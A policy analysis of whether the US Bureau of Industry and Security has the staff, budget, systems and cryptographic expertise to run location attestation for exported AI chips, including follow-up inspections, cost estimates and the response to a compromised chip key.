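The number of staff needed depends mostly on how many cases they can close without travelling. Suppose an average case takes four hours at a desk to check the registry, look at neighbouring sites, call the owner and write up the result. At 1,800 working hours a year, 7,300 cases would occupy about 16 people. If one case in ten also needed a visit, and each visit took two people a week including travel, the visits would occupy another 32 people. If only one case in a hundred needed a visit, the visits would occupy about three.

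BIS officials already visit foreign buyers to see whether goods are where they should be, but these end-use checks have to cover all kinds of controlled goods. Suppose, again for illustration, that BIS could complete 1,000 of them a year. The 730 visits in the example would use nearly three-quarters of that capacity. If every case needed a visit, BIS could reach only one in seven, even if it stopped checking everything else.

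Avellar and Grunewald suggest cheaper ways to follow up. An inspector can direct a live video tour and give the data centre's staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code, which make it harder to pass off a faked or pre-recorded video. BIS can also tell the owner to ship particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which is difficult if the chips are in another country. Avellar and Grunewald rate these requests as highly effective.

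CSET is more sceptical. According to Feldgoise's summary for Tavenner, CSET judges that only pings and physical inspections are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough for BIS to accept at first, and that video and mail-in inspections are not secure enough. But CSET was judging them as ways to verify location in general. A video tour would be a poor way to clear an owner whose chips had been silent for two months, but it may be enough to confirm that a cooperative owner's cooling system has flooded, and such cases would make up much of the workload.

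### The dummy servers

The reliability of a visit also depends on who conducts it. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another was a senior employee.

As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the men had non-working replica servers displayed in place of equipment that had already gone to China. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. These are allegations, but the method needs no advanced technology, and others could copy it.

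The dummies would have failed an attestation check because a server that does not work cannot sign anything, so a ping-based system would probably have raised an alert. But if the agency had then sent someone only to compare serial numbers, that person might have found every label in place and wrongly dismissed the alert.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of everyone present with a list submitted in advance, check that the equipment runs, and examine the labels for tampering. They also propose a stronger test, in which the inspector uses serial numbers to screen the equipment and then requests a signed report from a powered-on chip.

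That test requires some technical skill. The inspector would need to generate the nonce and check the signature on a trusted laptop, because the owner could make their screen show anything. The inspector would also have to match the chip's key to the registry, since a genuine chip borrowed from another customer would produce a valid signature too. The machine would have to be off the network during the test, or a dummy with a working network card could forward the nonce to the real chip in China and return its answer. A cryptographer wouldn't need to go on every trip, but somebody with that knowledge has to write the procedure, build the tools and train the inspectors.

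Inspectors at a large site can test only a sample of the chips, so they also need some statistics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chips are dummies. A random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one dummy. If only 10 are dummies, the chance falls to about 26%. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, because the owner would direct them to the working racks.

Poor records make the inspector's job harder, but Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a site should hold can still notice if the building is far too small for them. Shipping chips to an embassy would still require skilled staff, who would have to recognise replicas and chips carrying another chip's serial number. The embassy would also need secure storage and a standard way to receive the hardware.

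### What the cost estimates cover

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a ping system would cost under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, or roughly $13 million to $63 million over five years. They cite IAPS's earlier paper for these numbers, although that paper's headline estimate of under $1 million is less than the landmark servers would cost in one year.

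Avellar and Grunewald's range is hard to judge without knowing how many servers it pays for. According to R Street Institute, CSET's report on chip tracking estimates that 39 to 500 would be needed. With 500 servers, the range is $5,000 to $25,000 per server each year, which might pay for a hosted machine but not many staff to maintain it. With 39, it is about $64,000 to $320,000 per server, which could also pay for a good deal of staff time.

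Avellar and Grunewald reasonably call these sums low compared with chipmakers' profit margins. The landmark network would cost between $1.25 and $6.25 per chip each year if spread over two million chips. Avellar and Grunewald also expect the manufacturers to write the firmware and set up the landmarks, so governments would have to pay little of the cost.

Avellar and Grunewald's estimate leaves out most of the work in the example. It covers firmware and landmark servers, but not the chip registry, the desk investigations or the visits, even though they say that verification should lead to follow-up whenever there is reason to suspect a violation. At an assumed $200,000 a year per person, including travel, the example's staff of about 48 would cost nearly $10 million a year, which is towards the top of the range for the landmark servers. With ten times as many cases, follow-up would cost close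 to $100 million a year, while the cost of the servers would hardly change.

CSET compared pings with physical inspections. Feldgoise tells Tavenner that he and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption, at least within the range of conditions CSET simulated.

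Pings detect many diverted chips per dollar because, once the servers are running, checking another chip costs almost nothing, whereas another inspection requires another trip. But the measure, as Feldgoise describes it, counts a diverted chip as soon as a method detects it, and detection can still leave the diversion to be proved. A failed ping shows only that the chip's location has not been verified, while an inspector who finds a dummy server has physical evidence and can question the people there. A fair comparison of the cost of proving a diversion would therefore include the cost of following up failed pings, including visits that find only an innocent fault such as a broken router.

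The measure also leaves out deterrence. Feldgoise expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive and discourage some of it, though he says no one can know exactly how much. Inspections may also deter smugglers.

CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of physical inspections. The example supports that approach, but the number of inspections depends on how many false alarms there are. With 7,300 cases a year, inspecting one in ten means two visits every day of the year.

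## The Bureau of Industry and Security: staff, budget and computer systems

Two visits a day would take about half of BIS's current capacity for checks abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), its staff completed over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), or about four a day. That is more than the example's 1,000 a year, but would cover only about one in five of the 7,300 cases.

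### Positions and people

BIS's official figures count funded positions, some of which are empty. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, counted 585 positions at the end of fiscal 2024, of which 52 were vacant, leaving about 533 people. In spring 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, republished in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, cited federal personnel data showing that headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, which implies about 430 people. An unnamed person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the goal was to add 100 staff by July 2026, roughly enough to replace those who had left.

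Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and that the administration was asking for 669 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The total request is for 1,077 positions, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

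| | Latest figure | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 585 at the end of fiscal 2024 | 1,077 |
| Enforcement positions | 299 in fiscal 2026 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 in July 2026 | 65 |
| Technical staff on licence determinations | 33 in June 2025 | 38 more engineers and technical experts |
| Budget | $235 million enacted for fiscal 2026 | $450 million |

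About 150 of the enforcement staff were criminal investigators in June 2025. Field agents averaged 23 cases each (26 on another page of the same budget request), compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Alerts from chips would add to this backlog.

In June 2025 BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad, posted in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. The number has since roughly doubled, according to Kessler. None of those ten posts was in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, four of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for a higher risk of diversion. Agents based in the United States also travel to do checks where BIS has no officer.

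BIS's 33 technical staff decide whether particular goods need a licence and support criminal cases. When BIS asked for 19 more in 2025, it described them as engineers, chemists and biologists who would also serve as technical witnesses. Some of the technical staff presumably understand chips very well, but checking a chip's signatures is a different skill from knowing whether it needs a licence. The request divides BIS's staff into management, licensing and enforcement, with no separate count of people who run its computer systems.

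### What Congress has approved

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2024, and BIS committed about $200 million that year by also using money left over from earlier years. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are amounts that Congress approved or the administration requested, so they do not show what BIS spent.

The administration requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee backed the full amount in *House Report 119-272*, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science Bill Text* provided $211 million. The final act gave BIS $235 million, $44 million more than in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related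 Agencies (C-J-S)*.

The $450 million requested for 2027 has better support than the 2026 request had. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* again includes the full amount. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft with $414 million. If Congress again settled between the two figures, BIS would get most of its request.

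But neither bill is law. The government is running on a stopgap that largely keeps spending at 2026 levels and expires on 11 December. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, reports that as of late November the House had passed three of its twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. The White House budget office has since prepared for another stopgap, to last until 31 March, which would leave the final decision to a Congress with new Democratic majorities. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists some of the proposed exceptions to that stopgap, and BIS is not among them.

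Almost all of the $215 million increase would go to staff. By Kessler's figures, enforcement would get $179 million more, the engineers and technical experts $11.7 million, and investigations under Section 232, the law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, $20 million. That leaves about $4 million for everything else. The enforcement share might include some money for computer systems, but Commerce sought nearly $152 million of it for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Most of the rest would presumably pay for the other 57 new enforcement staff, who would generate leads and help prosecute cases.

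### The departures

Bloomberg found nearly 20% turnover among the BIS staff who write rules and process licences. More than 20 people familiar with the agency described the losses, and the reporters checked their accounts against LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website. BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025, according to two people who knew the data.

The Commerce Department declined to comment. The unnamed person familiar with BIS's operations blamed the fall in licences partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. The person also described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs. The White House defended BIS's "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over.

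On paper, those two causes could explain the whole fall. If applications dropped by 15% and the shutdown stopped all processing for 12% of the year, output would fall by about a quarter:

0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 0.75

But the shutdown may explain some of the missing applications, in which case this counts the same loss twice. Licensing was also already slow before the shutdown began in the autumn. In the first half of 2025, members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licences to ship chips to allied countries, roughly double the average for all licences in fiscal 2023. Bloomberg examined photographs of a licensing officer's procedures, which showed a pause on processing in March 2025. Staffing was probably one of several causes, and decisions by senior officials may have mattered as much.

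The staff who have left BIS include the director responsible for semiconductor licensing, at least 15 licensing officers and several engineers. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in Export Administration, the licensing unit, have changed hands since the start of 2025. BIS would need people like these to write the Chip Security Act's rule, because they know how exporters sell chips and which requirements exporters can evade.

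BIS's smaller Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services has reportedly lost an even larger share of its staff. About half of its roughly 85 people have left or been pushed out since Trump returned to office, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. The office screens foreign technology entering American supply chains, such as software in Chinese cars. Its staff analyse hardware and software and assess cybersecurity threats, which is closer to a verifier's work than anything else BIS describes in its budget request. Kessler told Congress that the office was heavily occupied with its rule on connected vehicles, and the budget request includes no increase for the office.

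Several people also told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The unnamed defender of BIS acknowledged tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog. Attestation would be hard to run that way because staff could not take each day's 20 cases to an under secretary. Senior officials would have to agree in advance what happens to a chip that fails and let others apply the policy.

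### Licensing systems and data

The harshest account of BIS's computers is *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff found that the core systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork fixes since. They called the technology "laughable" and concluded that BIS could not afford the infrastructure to analyse all the available data on diversion. The staff were arguing for more funding, but they had also reviewed BIS's records and spoken to current and former officials.

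According to GAO, BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system, the Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS). To consult the Defense, Energy and State departments, it sends applications through USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. Reports on the reliability of foreign buyers are kept on a separate classified website, and staff send further documents by classified email. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know when a reliability report existed.

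An investigator following up a chip that does not respond to a check would also need the licence, the buyer's history and any intelligence about the buyer. BIS's own staff can presumably find these records more easily than officials elsewhere, but they would still have to connect an unclassified record of the chip with classified reports on its owner. GAO found that no single BIS system holds all the information the reviewing agencies need.

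Customs records would fill only part of the gap. Exporters must file shipment data with the government under rules that BIS enforces, and this data can help show who sent what to whom. But the filings describe shipments and do not list the cryptographic keys of individual chips, so BIS would also need the manufacturer's list of chips to trace a key to a shipment.

BIS has told GAO that it could improve these systems by letting documents pass from CUESS into USXPORTS and by building a portal for classified information that all the reviewing agencies can use. The Defense Department would decide on any changes to USXPORTS itself. For fiscal 2025, BIS requested $3.5 million to begin a broader modernisation, but Congress kept its total budget at $191 million, so any such work had to come out of existing money. The only two increases listed in the 2026 request were for enforcement staff and engineers,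 not computer systems.

GAO also describes prolonged outages of USXPORTS, during which BIS gave the other departments access to CUESS. That works for licences because a person can log in to a different system and continue reading. A chip programmed to reply to only one verifier has no such fallback, although engineers could program it to try a second.

BIS runs at least one online service for industry, a portal opened in March 2025 where companies under the supply-chain rules can file declarations of conformity and request authorisations or advisory opinions. The portal can tolerate an overnight outage, because a compliance officer can try again in the morning. It is a modest start for an agency that might have to respond to requests from two million chips a day. Neither GAO's audit nor the programme descriptions in the 2026 request mention a BIS service that outside machines query around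 the clock.

### The standing jobs, one by one

The table compares the tasks needed to run an attestation service with the work BIS already does. "None described" means that the GAO audit and the 2026 programme descriptions mention no such work. BIS may still do some, since budget requests leave out a lot of detail and GAO was examining licensing.

| Job | Does BIS do it now? | Closest existing work |
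|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Something similar | Licence records |
| Verifier software | None described | Analysis of hardware and software in the supply-chain office |
| Reference values | No, and only the manufacturer can | Engineers' assessments of controlled goods |
| Revocation | Something similar | Lists of restricted companies |
| Landmark servers | None described | Officers posted abroad |
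| Protection of signing keys | None described | Handling of classified documents |
| Round-the-clock operations | None described | The industry portal and licensing systems |
| Investigation of failures | Yes, for controlled goods in general | End-use checks and criminal investigations |

BIS could feasibly build the chip registry. It processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in 2023, so it is used to recording buyers, goods and destinations. But a registry would need more upkeep than licence records, which describe planned sales and can stay largely unchanged once BIS has decided on the application. Owners would have to report each time they replaced a faulty chip, sold a server or moved a rack, and the registry would have to be updated. BIS would need a system that lets companies upload thousands of keys at once, and staff to follow up with companies that forget to report changes.

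BIS could hire contractors to write the verifier software, or adapt NVIDIA's. It would still need a few employees who could read the code, decide how the verifier should treat a certificate on hold, and notice when an update broke something. The supply-chain office is the obvious source, if enough of its technical staff remain.

Revoking an owner's chips, so that they no longer pass attestation, would require a judgement similar to those BIS already makes for the Entity List. The list restricts exports to foreign companies that BIS considers a risk, and BIS added 465 parties to it in 2023. But exporters can read the list at their own pace, while a verifier needs a signed answer about a particular key within seconds. BIS also decides on additions to the list together with other departments. That would be too slow for a stolen key, so someone would need the authority to block the key at once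 and hold the discussion afterwards.

BIS would have little to do to run landmark servers if it rented space in commercial data centres. Its 25 officers abroad could visit the sites and check that nobody had moved or tampered with a server, but they already have end-use checks to do and could not also repair the servers. The signing keys would be harder to manage. Staff who handle classified documents are used to strict rules about access, but a machine must be able to use a signing key at all times without anyone being able to copy it, which requires special hardware and people trained to run it.

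BIS is strongest at investigating failures. Its officers know how to visit a foreign company and ask where the goods are, and Kessler credits its agents with helping to obtain an indictment over servers diverted through Southeast Asia. They would need training to request and check a signed report from a chip, but far less than a cryptographer would need to become a good investigator.

### What more money would buy

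The budget increase that BIS has requested for 2027 could easily cover the cost. The 48 people in the earlier example would cost nearly $10 million a year, and landmark servers would add $12.5 million, at the top of the range given by Avellar and Grunewald at IAPS. The total, about $22 million, is a tenth of the requested increase.

Kessler thinks his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", and both parties support at least part of that growth. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the leaders of both appropriations committees to grant the increase in full. The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff recommended adequate funding in 2024, when their party held the White House.

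Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. BIS's own average is over $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year since 2012. That fits his claim, since each new agent or support post in the 2027 request would cost about $485,000. But a few very large penalties raise the average, such as the $1.19 billion one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In fiscal 2024, BIS's civil penalties and criminal fines came to roughly $11.5 million, or under $80,000 for each of its 150 or so investigators.

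Penalties have since risen steeply, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 by Kessler's count. He also lists a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, so large companies still account for much of the money. Attestation would probably turn up more shell companies and foreign resellers, which are harder to fine. Showing overworked agents where to look is therefore a better reason to fund it than the prospect of more penalties.

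More agents would also help with alerts. At 23 cases each, 150 investigators would have about 3,450 cases in total. Adding 290 agents would cut the caseload to about eight each, within the range that BIS considers normal at other agencies. Some agents might then have time for chip cases.

The request is weakest on the technical side. It assigns the 38 engineers to assess whether goods need licences and to testify in criminal cases. BIS could probably move a few of them to attestation. The Senate draft would also let it keep $94 million of its appropriation until spent, which would suit a system that takes several years to build. But the purposes Kessler set out in July do not include a verifier, a chip registry or landmark servers.

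A bill from Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim would bring in outside knowledge through new technical advisory committees, which would review export controls on technologies ranging from chips to robotics (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve for three years. A committee could help BIS spot a weak location-checking scheme before approving it, but it could not keep a scheme running.

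### Why it would take time

Even if Congress grants the full request, the money may come late. Under another stopgap, agencies generally cannot start new programmes without a specific exception, and they may slow hiring, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding*. If the Chip Security Act became law in mid-December and a stopgap lasted until 31 March, about half of Commerce's 210 days for its first report would pass before BIS received any of the increase.

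Hiring would then take months more. Much licensing and enforcement work runs on classified systems, so many recruits would need security clearances before they could do all of it. Federal pay scales also make it hard to compete with chip companies for security engineers. The request allows about $308,000 for each of the 38 technical positions, which has to cover salary, benefits and overheads. BIS might find it easier to recruit engineers who want to do public service or get a few years' experience of export controls, though they would probably not stay.

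GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Its last bureau-wide planning effort was in 2016, and GAO found no mention of that plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model to work out its more recent needs, but the material it provided did not include the model. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan. Without one, BIS could hire hundreds of agents and still not know how many people it needed to check attestations.

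New staff would also have plenty of other work. The November 2026 rule requires checks on who uses chips remotely, and the tariff investigations are due to get 40 positions of their own. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* notes that BIS had also paused, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extends its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. When that rule applies, staff have to trace who owns each company. The remote-computing rule requires similar skills, so BIS could train one group of analysts for both, but those analysts could not help with a broken verifier.

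Engineers would be the hardest BIS staff to split between attestation and their existing work. BIS asked for more of them in 2025 because new agents need technical staff to assess the goods in their cases, and it wanted to keep about one engineer for every five agents. If Congress funds 290 new agents and 38 engineers, there will be nearly eight new agents for every new engineer. Assigning an engineer to attestation would therefore leave a growing number of agents waiting for help with their cases.

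## Where governments keep cryptographic and chip expertise

BIS could borrow engineers from other agencies instead of taking its own away from criminal cases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards for cryptography, is part of the Commerce Department, like BIS, so the Secretary could ask its staff to help. The March version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, directs Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Defense Department includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Energy Department has national laboratories with long experience of secure electronics.

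How much any of them could help depends on the task, because attestation needs several skills that people rarely learn together.

### Four kinds of expertise

An attestation service needs people who can design protocols, evaluate chips and firmware, guard signing keys, and run a secure service every day.

Protocol designers decide what a chip signs and when, and work out what an attacker could do with the messages. They would notice, for example, that a dummy server could forward the nonce to a real chip elsewhere. Most of this work ends once other experts have reviewed the design, so a small team can do it and move on.

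To check whether a chip and its firmware behave as the design assumes, evaluators need laboratory equipment and preferably the manufacturer's design files, which are trade secrets. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using chips' protected areas to monitor AI. A certificate shows that NVIDIA vouches for a key, but outsiders can't tell from it how well the chip protects that key.

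Guarding a signing key depends mostly on procedure. Custodians keep the key inside a tamper-resistant device, require several people to be present for sensitive operations, log every use and rehearse replacing the key. Operations staff patch the servers, watch for intruders and answer calls at night.

A cryptographer can specify that a chip must sign its replies, but someone who knows the chip has to decide which part of it does the signing. According to R Street Institute, CSET compared signing in software, firmware and hardware. Software was the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware was the most secure but could not cover chips already in use, so CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. The messages could look identical in all three cases, but some would be much harder to forge than others.

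Firmware signing is safe only if the owner cannot reinstall an older version with a known flaw. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), H100s appear to have protection against this, but it is probably not secure enough, so governments might need new chips. The protocol's designers would not find this weakness by studying the protocol, and the evaluator who did find it might have no experience running a server that millions of machines depend on.

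### NIST and its AI centre

The US government's AI safety institute was set up to test AI models, though it may seem a natural home for attestation checks on chips. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

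NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the centre, including evaluating American and foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and helping to write voluntary standards. None mentions chips, attestation or hardware verification. The centre's leaders could include some hardware work under the task of improving the security of AI systems, but they would be adding to the centre's stated mission.

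CAISI would also have little money for this work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each employee cost as much as one of BIS's proposed technical staff, the whole budget would pay for about 32 people, leaving nothing for computers. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but that estimate is for testing models.

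Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many consider CAISI's staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. However, the centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report. His predecessor lasted only days. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. This is a reason to hesitate before relying on the centre for attestation results that need to be free of political pressure.

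NIST's cryptographers are a better match. They choose and publish the algorithms that federal agencies use for digital signatures and could review a location-checking protocol without much preparation. They would also know about a deadline that BIS might overlook for replacing today's common public-key signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the government's most important systems must switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, and that NIST plans to disallow the vulnerable algorithms after 2035. If the Chip Security Act's requirement took effect in December 2027, the first chips under it could still be in service at the end of 2031. A protocol designer would therefore have to ask now whether those chips can change their signature algorithm, because NIST says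 past changes like this have taken 10 to 20 years.

NIST also checks cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and signing. Private laboratories test the modules, and NIST staff review the reports. Staff take up a report "as resources become available" after the laboratory has paid a fee, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, which records the list daily, shows 198 modules for 10 September 2026.

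This is the closest thing in the civilian government to routine evaluation of security hardware, but it is slow. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, found that the 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days. In February 2026 the software company CIQ (2026) announced that one of its modules had entered the process and that it expected full validation in the second quarter of 2027, at least 14 months later. NIST told CyberScoop that it had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, despite losing staff. A year's wait may be acceptable for a new device that will hold the verifier's signing key, but it would be too long for an emergency firmware update to two million chips.

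### The NSA and the national laboratories

The NSA has all four kinds of expertise. It designs cryptographic systems, evaluates equipment, manages keys for the military and runs secure networks around the clock. It also sets the algorithms for national security systems, which have their own timetable for switching to quantum-resistant cryptography. According to CIQ, the main milestones start in 2027 and the switch is due to be complete by 2035.

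The NSA's budget and headcount are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it could spare. Its role as a spy agency is a bigger difficulty. A data centre in Malaysia might agree to answer timed signals from a trade regulator but refuse to answer the NSA. The agency may also keep quiet about a flaw it finds in a chip that foreign governments use, because it could use the flaw for spying. Its engineers could still review BIS's designs in private, but the NSA would be a poor choice to run the verifier.

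The national laboratories have fewer of these problems. Sandia, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, has designed electronics for the weapons for decades and knows how to protect secrets in a device that an enemy might capture. Such a laboratory could test NVIDIA's claims about key protection and tell BIS which to believe, but it would not normally run a public service for foreign companies.

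The national laboratories' stated AI mission is to use AI for science, not to check chips. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes this work as the Genesis Mission, which also involves 15 federal agencies, industry and academia. Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has its heaviest workload since the Cold War. It lost 236 of its 1,991 federal employees between late 2024 and early 2026. Those employees supervise the work and don't include the laboratories' own scientists, most of whom work for contractors. Commerce could pay for a small team of chip evaluators, but it would have to compete with a weapons programme worth roughly $200 billion over two decades.

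### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. These ratios imply that AISI's budget is roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. AISI built its reputation on finding weaknesses in AI models, which is a different skill from examining chips.

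The institute's connections may matter more than its size. Transformer reports that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and that it appointed a former chief AI officer at GCHQ as interim director. The institute can therefore consult people there about keys and secure hardware, and BIS could use a similar arrangement. But involving the NSA or GCHQ raises similar questions of trust abroad.

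The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, while member states issue licences for controlled exports. National cybersecurity agencies, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, certify secure chips for products like smart cards. Their experience is unusually relevant because a bank card, like an AI chip under export control, has to keep its key secret from whoever holds it.

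| Body | Main relevant work today | Staff or budget | Best use in attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing AI models | $10 million a year | Linking AI companies with NIST's specialists |
| NIST's cryptography and validation staff | Cryptographic standards and module validation | 198 modules in process in September 2026 | Designing protocols; approving devices that hold keys |
| NSA | Cryptography for national security systems | Classified | Reviewing designs and key procedures in private |
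| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear weapons and AI for science | 1,755 federal staff at the agency overseeing the weapons laboratories | Evaluating chips and firmware |
| UK AISI | Testing AI models | About $60 million to $80 million a year | Drawing on the National Cyber Security Centre |
| EU AI Office | Supervising general-purpose AI models | Part of the European Commission | Coordinating with national cybersecurity agencies |

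Safety institutes could take on more hardware work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these institutes fund research on verification and join pilot programmes, and suggests a NIST contest to look for flaws in the results. This work would suit institutes that already know how to attack a system and report what they find. They would have to hire hardware specialists first, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told Congress that even specialists in testing AI models are hard to recruit.

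### A week with a broken key

Suppose a researcher shows that someone with physical access to a widely used AI chip can extract its secret key. A decoy computer in Malaysia could then answer attestation checks in place of a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) treats this as a realistic danger because NVIDIA did not design its chips' confidential-computing features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

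The government would face at least four decisions within a week.

| Decision | What it depends on | Who could make it today |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips to treat as affected | Which models share the flaw, and where those chips are | NVIDIA can count the chips it made; no agency has a registry showing where they are |
| Whether to revoke the keys | The cost of extracting each key, and the number of honest owners who would fail | NVIDIA, for its own certificates; anyone running a verifier, for its own blocklist |
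| What replaces the key | Whether the chip can hold a new key that the attacker cannot also get | NVIDIA, for firmware; BIS could ask for inspections as a condition of new licences |
| What to tell chip owners | Whether the details help owners more than smugglers | NVIDIA on the flaw; BIS on the owners' legal duties |

Someone would have to confirm the finding before making any of these decisions. NVIDIA could do it fastest but has an interest in playing the flaw down. A national laboratory would be more independent, though it could start within days only if it already had a contract, sample chips and some of NVIDIA's design files.

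Whether to revoke the keys depends on how much the attack costs. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would normally have to repeat the extraction for every chip. If one extraction cost more than the chip, the attack would matter only for a few very valuable uses, and revoking every key would be an overreaction. But if the cost fell to a few hundred dollars, a passing check from that chip model would prove little. The researcher who found the flaw may not know the cost, so BIS would need an evaluator who could estimate it and update the estimate as other people improved the method.

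Revoking everything would also overwhelm the investigators. Suppose 500,000 of the two million chips in the earlier example were the affected model. At 100 chips per case, their failures would create 5,000 cases at once, about eight months' normal work. If each case needed a visit, BIS would take about three and a half years to finish at its fiscal 2024 rate, even if it checked nothing else.

BIS could instead keep accepting the old keys with a warning and require extra evidence from the riskiest sites. A small data centre in a country with a history of diversion might have to accept an inspection within two weeks, while a large cloud company in Ireland might get six months. These rules reflect how much smuggling the government is willing to risk, so NVIDIA's engineers could not set them for BIS.

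Replacing the key is difficult. If NVIDIA sent a new key over the internet, it would need to make sure the real chip received it. A chip usually proves its identity by signing with its old key, but the attacker has that key too, so the decoy computer in Malaysia could request the new key and receive it. Someone would have to install the new key on the chip in person, or the manufacturer would need another secret in the chip that the attack had not exposed. If neither were possible, owners might have to replace the hardware, as Baker and colleagues warn for insecure chips generally.

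The notice to owners could come out within a day or two if somebody had drafted it in advance. It should list the affected chips and state whether they will keep passing, what extra evidence BIS will accept and when the rules will change again. NIST's public vulnerability database could carry the technical entry, but that would not show whether a data centre had broken export control law. BIS would have to answer that question itself, and quickly, because cautious owners might otherwise switch off chips they were allowed to run.

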